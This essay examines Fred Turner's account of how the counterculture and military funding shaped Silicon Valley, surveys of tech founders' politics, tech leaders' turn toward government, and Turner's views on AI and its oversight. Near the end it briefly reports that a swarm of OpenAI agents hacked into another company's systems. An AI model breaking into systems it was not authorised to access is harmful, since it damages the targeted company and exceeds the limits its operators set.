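Stewart Brand made the strongest claim for the counterculture in "We Owe It All to the Hippies," a 1995 article for Time, where he wrote that the computer revolution was the real legacy of the sixties generation. Turner treats this account as popular legend.

They also owed a good deal to the Pentagon. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, the journalist Gregory Ferenstein recalls that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, credits a military research laboratory with funding an early prototype, which public universities then expanded. Later the money came from venture capitalists, who back young companies that might grow exponentially. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives these investors a central part in deciding which technologies get built. Unlike a commune, a company with such investors needs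 to grow exponentially, and this alone would give it a reason to want more users and fewer rules.

Turner used this sort of explanation himself when it fit the facts. When the interviewer suggested that Silicon Valley's worship of youth might come from the 1960s, Turner replied that the industry wasn't young while the government was paying for it. He said start-ups began to prize young workers in the 1980s because they wanted people who had recent training, had no children and could work ninety hours a week.

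The military-funding explanation also conflicts less with Turner's book than with the short version of his argument in the interview. A review of the book on SIGCIS, a mailing list for historians of computing, highlights his argument that Brand's circle was closer to the Cold War research world than it believed. The circle favored systems thinking and working across disciplines without a hierarchy, both of which were already common in military laboratories.

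The New Left is harder to fit into Turner's account. Lee Felsenstein came out of the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley and wrote for radical underground newspapers, according to Mindplex (2024). He later moderated the Homebrew Computer Club, where Apple began. In the interview, the New Communalists are "where the tech world gets its mojo" and the New Left does politics, but Felsenstein was active in both politics and technology. *Radical Nerds*, a magazine article from the 1990s, reverses the direction of influence, saying that hackers converted Brand and Timothy Leary, the advocate of LSD, "from LSD to http." One man's case doesn't overturn Turner's history, but Felsenstein held an important place in that history, and he shows that a person could want personal computers for the New Left's reasons.

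The overlap between the counterculture and Silicon Valley could also be a coincidence, since the counterculture was so widespread in the Bay Area that any industry growing there in the 1970s would have hired some of its members. A 2006 newspaper review, reposted as Arthur's *A crunchy granola path from macrame and LSD to Wikipedia and Google*, raises this objection and answers that Turner shows a deeper continuity, since cybernetics had already taught people to think of humans and machines as parts of one system. That does show a continuity of ideas, but Issues in Science and Technology's *How the Internet Got Its Groove* is more doubtful about Turner's step from the language of certain thinkers to their influence on everyone else. A stronger test would compare the Bay Area with another place that had military money and good engineers, such as greater Boston, to see what the communes added.

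The communes may have added less to the technology than to the way people talked about it. Many technologists of the personal computer generation were "pretty straight-laced", according to a speaker in Big Think's *Computing history*, but they shared the belief that computers would empower people. This fits Turner's book quite well, but fits less well with the idea that the communes explain how the companies behave.

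### Brand and the question of innocence

Turner's critics on the left thought he was too nice to Brand. They had a point, because a historian who takes a gifted promoter at his word may end up repeating the promotion. In 2017 Turner also said he "really" admired Elon Musk.

He has since been more open about what bothered him. He told Sun that one of his most painful moments with the Whole Earth Catalog was finding a 1969 advertisement for used military gear. Large numbers of American soldiers were dying in Vietnam, and the Catalog was recommending their cast-offs for personal development. He had spent years with veterans and thought nobody with any feeling for the war could have written it. He says he now sides with the New Left.

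Turner was always harder on the communes than on Brand, though some of his evidence is thin. In the interview he mentioned women putting bleach in the water as if they were typical, but the example comes from the memories of Brand's former wife Lois, as he explains in *Machine Politics*. She visited several communes with Brand in 1968 and recalled that the men did "important stuff" like putting up domes. Her memories are good evidence about the communes she saw, but those were a small sample of the thousands that existed.

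Turner does defend Brand against the charge that he and his friends sold out. Sun asked how the libertarian right had "co-opted" a movement that began at the grass roots, to the point where Wired was celebrating the Republican politician Newt Gingrich. Turner rejected the word because Brand had never stood outside commerce. Brand started a catalogue to change society because he thought business was the best way to do it, and he later helped found a consultancy that advised Royal Dutch Shell. Gingrich hated the drugs and the free love but liked the entrepreneurs, so there was nothing for him to corrupt. Turner calls the belief in a pure beginning "Bambi Syndrome", after the film in which everything is fine until Bambi's mother dies.

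Turner isn't entirely free of the syndrome. In the 2017 interview he said that Apple had "co-opted" emblems of the counterculture, and in *Machine Politics* he wrote that the big platforms often began with a dream of communities like the WELL and had since become "radically commercialized." The positions are compatible if Brand's circle always liked business but a more intrusive kind of business came later, though that story still has a before and an after.

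In the 1990s, the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had described the same alliance in their essay "The Californian Ideology", their name for Silicon Valley's mix of hippie freedom and free-market enterprise. *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, which builds on their work, calls the mix "deeply contradictory but politically very powerful". Turner sees less of a contradiction, because these hippies had given up on politics and were comfortable with consumer culture. Both versions depend on the assumption that the people who run technology companies ended up as some kind of libertarian.

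### Are technology leaders libertarians?

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, as it stood in 2013. After small trial surveys, they wrote to 4,245 people, and 691 (16 per cent) replied. They dropped 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the rest were millionaires, and a typical respondent ran a company of about 100 employees. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week of February 2017.

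The founders were mostly Democrats: 75.2 per cent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 8.8 per cent Donald Trump. They were also happy to pay tax. Some 82 per cent favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 83 per cent wanted to raise taxes on people earning over a million dollars a year. On regulation they looked like Republican donors. 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors. The survey also offered four combinations of views on taxing the rich for social programmes and tightly regulating business:

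| Group | Redistribute, don't regulate tightly | Redistribute and regulate tightly |
|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 60.1% | 17.9% |
| Democratic donors | 34.7% | 62.6% |
| Republican donors | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| Millionaires in the public | 30.3% | 31.8% |

Only 23.5 per cent of founders agreed with a description of libertarian philosophy, but it was an extreme one, in which government provides only defence and police so that people can earn whatever they can. A founder could reject that and still want the government to leave his company alone. Oddly, 43.8 per cent of ordinary Democrats agreed with it, perhaps because many of them liked the part about being left alone to earn. The four combinations are better evidence, and they show that most founders were libertarian about business but not about the welfare state.

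The survey also helps separate belief from business interest, because it asked founders about industries outside technology. As one would expect, 93 per cent of founders said it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times. The researchers asked other founders, chosen at random, about florists who raise prices on a holiday, and 96 per cent called that fair, while 61 per cent of ordinary Democrats called it unfair. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurance and oil, by about the same margin as for technology. In a separate survey in March 2018, 57 per cent of Stanford computer science students, few of whom can have had a company to protect, chose redistribution without tight regulation, against 39 per cent of biology students.

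Broockman and colleagues conclude that founders believe in markets beyond what their interests explain. The evidence about florists' pricing is persuasive, though founders may sympathize with anyone who sets prices. The results on unions, however, are evidence against this conclusion. Computer science students, most of whom don't employ anyone, held views on unions similar to those of other Democrats. Hostility to unions may therefore come from being an employer, or at least from working in the industry.

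Ferenstein answered the charge of opportunism separately, in the Brookings article. He had talked with dozens of founders before the survey and found that they had a coherent philosophy based on optimism about the future. 80 per cent of those surveyed would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth, which is the abundance argument that Sun put to Turner. (Google and Facebook are donors to Brookings, as the article discloses.)

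These findings support Turner's view that Silicon Valley's libertarian reputation was exaggerated in 2017 and that its dislike of regulation was not only a calculation. They don't test his historical account. Broockman and colleagues mention the industry's countercultural origins as a reason to expect founders to be liberal on social questions, but they didn't ask about communes, or about whether a product that works is an ethical product. They also surveyed founders, whereas Turner was mostly talking about engineers at large firms. And a sample of founders with about 100 employees is weak evidence about the handful of billionaires who, as Turner said, get most of the attention.

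His own evidence was the Silicon Valley Index, which he read as showing a steadily liberal and Democratic region. Election results support this. In 2016 Clinton won Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, by 52 points, according to Good Authority's *America's tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017). The county moved 8 points towards Trump in 2024, but so did California as a whole, and almost seven in ten voters there still voted against him, as Fortune (2025) reported. But the region's residents include nurses, teachers and bus drivers, and many people who can't vote. Turner himself thought that 40 per cent of residents were born abroad. A Democratic county is therefore weak evidence about people who work in technology, and even weaker evidence about the people who run it. The founders survey, published three months before his interview, would have been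 better evidence.

That survey is now nearly ten years old. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, suspected that technology's elite had since moved right on other issues, such as Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but he had no new survey to confirm it. He wrote that they had always seen themselves as countercultural rebels and were now rebelling against the left because it dominated the culture.

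## After 2017: technology leaders in government, and Turner on AI

### Google and the Pentagon

In the spring of 2018, some Google employees resigned over Project Maven, a programme in which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone images. Turner was one of many academics who had signed an open letter urging Google to withdraw. In *Turner*, an Axios interview that May, he called the resignations "an act of courage", but the contract did not surprise him. He said the industry had worked for the military from the start and had never stopped. DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, had paid for self-driving car competitions without worrying anybody, because people don't think of a car as a weapon.

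Turner had become more critical of the companies in the half-year since the Logic interview, where he had mostly treated the wish to change the world as sincere. Now he said that the companies cultivated their naivety, and that they were businesses like any other and would take military contracts too.

The resignations also count against Turner's picture of engineers who leave it to others to ask about the consequences of their work. They were part of a wider protest. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, recalls that during the first Trump administration technology workers staged walkouts, formed unions and made their employers give up lucrative contracts for surveillance, military and immigration work. The workers were using the New Left's methods inside companies whose origins Turner had traced to the New Communalists.

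This did not last. Weber (2026) writes in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley* that after the 2024 election companies quickly dropped their diversity commitments and stopped defending immigrants, and that military technology is now the most popular field for venture capital outside AI. *Silicon Valley Goes To War* (Fang, 2026) describes an industry that once promised convenience and now wants to defend the West.

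### Does joining a government count as politics?

Technology executives stood behind Donald Trump at his second inauguration in January 2025, and JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, became vice-president. Trump put Elon Musk in charge of a new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to audit and overhaul federal agencies, including the Social Security Administration. Some of the people Turner had described in 2017 as hoping to do without politics were now helping to run the country.

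*Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (*American Affairs*, 2025), whose author identifies with the industry, says it is increasingly hard to believe that technology people scorn public institutions. Groups with technology backing had won races for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and school board. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was working with the National Science Foundation on new ways to fund research and lobbying for faster environmental reviews and clinical trials. The essay says the backlash of the 2010s split the industry into movements that disagree about immigration and tariffs but agree that stagnation is the enemy. The author thinks these movements want a government that can get things done, and compares them to Alexander Hamilton rather than Thomas Jefferson.

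The school board is the best evidence here against Turner. To win a seat, a candidate has to persuade voters who may want something else for the schools, which is open negotiation through an institution. DOGE is much weaker evidence, because Musk was inside the government but unelected, and he could treat an agency as an inefficient system without bargaining with the people who depended on it. Turner could fairly call this engineering applied to the state. But he can't use that answer every time, because if staying out of government and going into it both count as avoiding politics, no evidence could count against him.

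Schneider thinks the Californian Ideology is back, "if it ever really left." His main example is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and long-time Democrat who was dismayed when employees at companies he had invested in questioned the effects of their products. Andreessen backed Trump and told a New York Times columnist that the Californian Ideology had been "real and correct". On this reading, he went into politics to keep politics out of technology and markets. According to Weber, Andreessen's firm had spent more than $115 million on the midterm elections by May 2026, more than any other donor in the country.

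This explains better than American Affairs does why people who dislike government would want to run it. But only the free-market half of the Californian Ideology has come back. Weber, who edited a magazine about the internet business in 1990s San Francisco, misses the countercultural half. He points out that Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among its enemies.

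Adrian Daub, a professor at Stanford, doubts that the industry as a whole has changed its politics. *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), from the podcast Straight White American Jesus, summarises his view that a small class of billionaires, including Andreessen, Musk and Peter Thiel, became radical in reaction to the social pressures that followed the pandemic and to the MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements. He also thinks that the counterculture helped to produce a kind of power whose holders do not recognise it as power, which is very close to Turner's argument in 2017. Daub's view fits the founders survey and the election results in Santa Clara County. It can explain why whole companies changed course after 2024 only if a few people at the top can decide for everyone else, as they can in many of these companies.

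Other writers disagree about whether the billionaires embraced Trump for money or from conviction. Compact's *The Nerd Reich* contrasts Silverman, who argues that pandemic-era inflation threatened the industry so badly that it had to bend government policy, with Gil Durán, who thinks the embrace of Trump revealed what the industry's leaders had believed all along. This is much the same dispute as the one over Facebook's hands-off attitude in 2017, and it is no easier to settle, because a billionaire who wants less regulation has both motives.

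### The company as a model for society

Turner's own explanation starts with how the companies are run. He told Sun in 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him the last word on every decision at Facebook, which makes the company a dictatorship, whether or not he behaves like a dictator. Founders with this much control make enormous sums, and their companies seem to them to run smoothly. A government that has to answer to people of every class and ability looks slow and wasteful by comparison. Turner thinks these leaders conclude that society would work better if somebody ran it the same way. He calls this "techno-fascism", though he knows many people find the word too extreme, and compares the promise of efficiency to Mussolini's promise to make the trains run on time.

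The account fits DOGE and its name well. It also shows where the leaders' reasoning fails, because a company can dismiss employees it doesn't need and ignore customers who don't pay, but a government has to keep dealing with everyone. Turner adds that Amazon looks like a success mainly to people who don't work in its warehouses.

Turner needs more evidence than this to use the word "fascism". The car executives of the 1950s, whom he rather admires, also ran companies from the top down. He does have other grounds. He told Sun that masked troops were seizing American citizens in the streets. In CAPTivated's *The Personalized Public Sphere with Fred Turner*, a podcast recorded around November 2025, he said that people at Silicon Valley dinners talk openly and favourably about eugenics. If such talk is common, it is better evidence of fascism than any share structure, but he named nobody. He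 also listed Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai alongside Musk and Thiel without saying what either man had done to belong there.

The historian Quinn Slobodian makes a narrower claim about much of the same subject. In Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*, he argues that technology billionaires want to make the government a client that depends on their companies, which then take over public functions without democratic control. Anyone can check this by identifying which functions the government could no longer perform without a particular supplier.

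Schradie, in *The Roots of Techo-Fascism*, credits Turner with tracing both the hopes for digital democracy and the present authoritarianism to the communes' focus on the individual. This may overstate the communes' influence. If that focus could lead equally well to a free internet or to its opposite, it doesn't explain why one happened in 2025 rather than the other. Turner seems to rely on this explanation less than he once did. He told Sun that the old faith in business and technical systems "sets the stage" for the turn to the right, but that money made the difference.

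### The Texan Ideology

In autumn 2025 Turner published an essay in The Baffler called "The Texan Ideology", his name for an outlook that joins resource extraction, Christianity and deregulation. He begins at Tesla's factory outside Austin, which has twenty thousand employees. (Roughly) Daily's *I have said that Texas is a state of mind* reprints passages in which he argues that the industry spent the 1990s building a network to connect people, and that a loose hippie spirituality suited the work. The network is now finished, he says, and the profit comes from turning the data people produce into patterns that companies can sell. He regards this as a form of extraction, which Texas has practiced for two centuries, first with cotton picked by slaves and later with oil.

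Religion is also part of what Texas offers. Turner thinks the state's dominant Christianity venerates successful men more than it cares for the poor, and so leads to "private compounds, not soup kitchens." His examples are Musk, who calls himself a cultural Christian, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, who is Jewish and promotes "Judeo-Christian" values. Lonsdale brought his free-market think tank with him from California and helped found a university in Austin.

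The economic half of the argument is stronger. Turner compared the platforms to extraction industries in 2019, when hardly anyone was talking about Texas, and the comparison applies equally well to a company that stays in California. The religious half depends on a few prominent men, one of whom says he doesn't go to church. Low taxes and friendly regulators could have attracted them even without the influence of the Southern Baptists. The move itself may not last. New Books Network's *Fred Turner on Countercultures, Cybercultures, and Californian and Texan Ideologies*, which introduces an April 2025 conversation with Turner, calls it "perhaps only brief".

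Turner thinks the ideology is already travelling back. In February 2025 the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication that Thiel co-founded, called for deregulation and the conquest of Greenland and Mars, and praised space as an unregulated frontier. Turner had told Logic in 2017 that the language of the frontier had vanished from national politics, but it returned less than a decade later.

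### What Turner kept and what he changed

Turner's remedy and his definition of politics have hardly changed since 2017. In *个人计算机与反文化篇(二)*, a 2023 Chinese interview with 黄, 崔 and 蔡, he said that "the answer is in politics, not in technology". In 2025 he still warned against mistaking expression for action, telling CAPTivated that being vocal online does not prepare people for when the authorities push back. Instead of traffic laws, he now talked about seat belts, which car companies resisted until legislators required them, and the break-up of the oil conglomerates. He had also followed his own advice by joining a new faculty union at Stanford, to which about 200 of the 2,000 faculty belonged.

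His view of the people changed much more. In 2017 he was explaining puzzled engineers and said he really admired Musk, but by 2025 he was explaining a handful of executives who knew they had power and wanted more. Turner needed the new argument because the old one, that people can hold power without noticing it, does not describe Musk at DOGE. He has not withdrawn the old argument, and it may still hold for the engineers who work for these executives.

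He also became more critical of his own profession. He told CAPTivated that many media scholars of the 1990s had believed the utopian promises, and that scholars need enough distance from the Valley's money "to actually call nonsense when we see it."

### Turner on AI

Turner was not alarmed by AI, though Sun expected him to be because it lets people spend their time with machines instead of one another. He said AI was "a whole lot less important than people think it is", mainly an extension of search and to some degree of social media. He had lived through similar excitement before, and recalled that automation in the early 1960s was supposed to leave whole generations without work, but people found things to do. He used AI to see how his writing would read in the style of Time magazine, but would not use it for real historical research. He thought it was about as good as Wikipedia, or "about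 70% good".

He said he would hold this view until AI became a lot more effective, and by late 2026 it had. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. A search engine could not have found that proof, because nobody had written it before.

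These results don't test the work Turner knows best, which is interpreting texts from the past. AI also still makes mistakes on matters that concern him. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. But his claim was about AI's importance in general, and by his own standard he should now give it up. He made it in 2025, before most of this evidence appeared, and may well have changed his mind.

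He also ranked AI below the future of democracy, military policy, economic policy and the distribution of resources. A much better AI could still rank below all of these, but it is harder to separate from them once it can do a large share of paid work. An example Turner gave Sun also suggests this overlap. A former student of his had studied digital battlefield displays, which sped up decisions so much that a soldier could fire before he had finished deciding to.

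Turner calls general intelligence, the industry's goal of a machine with human-like abilities, "a fantasy." He told CAPTivated that nobody specifies what it means, just as nobody in the 1990s specified what "connection" meant, and that the vagueness is useful because it can justify anything. He would rather develop AI for particular areas where it works, such as drug research and some kinds of programming, and have each institution decide how to use it based on its mission. This is sensible advice for a hospital choosing software, but it is less helpful for a system that can do many jobs at once, because no single institution is responsible for all of them.

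### Who gains from the alarm

Turner told Sun that people in AI and related industries were the ones pushing AI into the centre of public discussion, while shoe manufacturers were complaining about tariffs. He cited a 1990s article by Rob Kling and Susan Iacono on "computerization movements", which form around a new technology and insist on its importance. Even critics within such a movement help it, because they also keep attention on the technology. He added that makers of new devices attach them to stories that already work in Washington, such as the need to defend America against China.

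By autumn 2026 the worry had spread far beyond the industry. The main finding of AP-NORC's October 2026 poll is its title, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) describes a meeting with a congresswoman in suburban New Jersey, where his neighbours asked about data centres and about machines that improve themselves and take over the world. A poll can't show where people got a worry from, and some of what the neighbours had been reading did come from the industry, including a report by Anthropic on criminal uses of its models. But they had also read that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company's systems in July, an actual event that people could find alarming without a marketing campaign.

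The industry may still gain from the way its leaders talk about AI. Barrett calls their warnings misdirection because chief executives describe a terrible danger as if they were bystanders and someone else should prevent it. Daub similarly considers describing AI as unstoppable a deliberate way to avoid regulation. Yet it would be odd for a company to want the public to favor slowing AI down.

Turner's forecast about AI should be judged separately from his point about who benefits. He combined them when he said that there was "a big hustle underway" and that the machines were less effective than their makers claimed. He was wrong about how effective AI would soon be, but he can still be right that its makers gain when everyone discusses it in their terms, because they can profit from true claims as well as false ones. If anything, their influence over the discussion matters more when the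 product is powerful.

Turner's best remark on the subject also doesn't depend on AI being unimportant. At a Stanford event, he heard two eminent speakers contrast Europe and America. One said, "They regulate," and the other said, "We innovate." Turner's reply, as he told it to Sun, was "Regulation is social innovation." A seat belt law, for example, is an invention too, and it took as much persuading as engineering.

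### A measure and an examiner

Two proposals from autumn 2026 are a useful test of Turner's distinction between engineering and politics, although he did not make the comparison himself. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that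 using it would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for success.

All three objections are about whether the measure works. Turner would ask who sets the limits and who decides that the safeguards are adequate. In the proposal, the companies agree on the limits among themselves, and to that extent it substitutes engineering for politics. A good measure would still be worth having, because a limit is useless without a way to tell whether it has been exceeded. A legislature could adopt the measure and put its own officials in charge of it.

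The other case involves outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic (October 2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with METR and three other groups, which publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

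This is much closer to Turner's hospital, with its constant mutual checking, and it is the beginning of an institution. But a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't choose or dismiss him, whereas METR and the others are there because the companies invited them. So far, the public's only role is to read what they publish.
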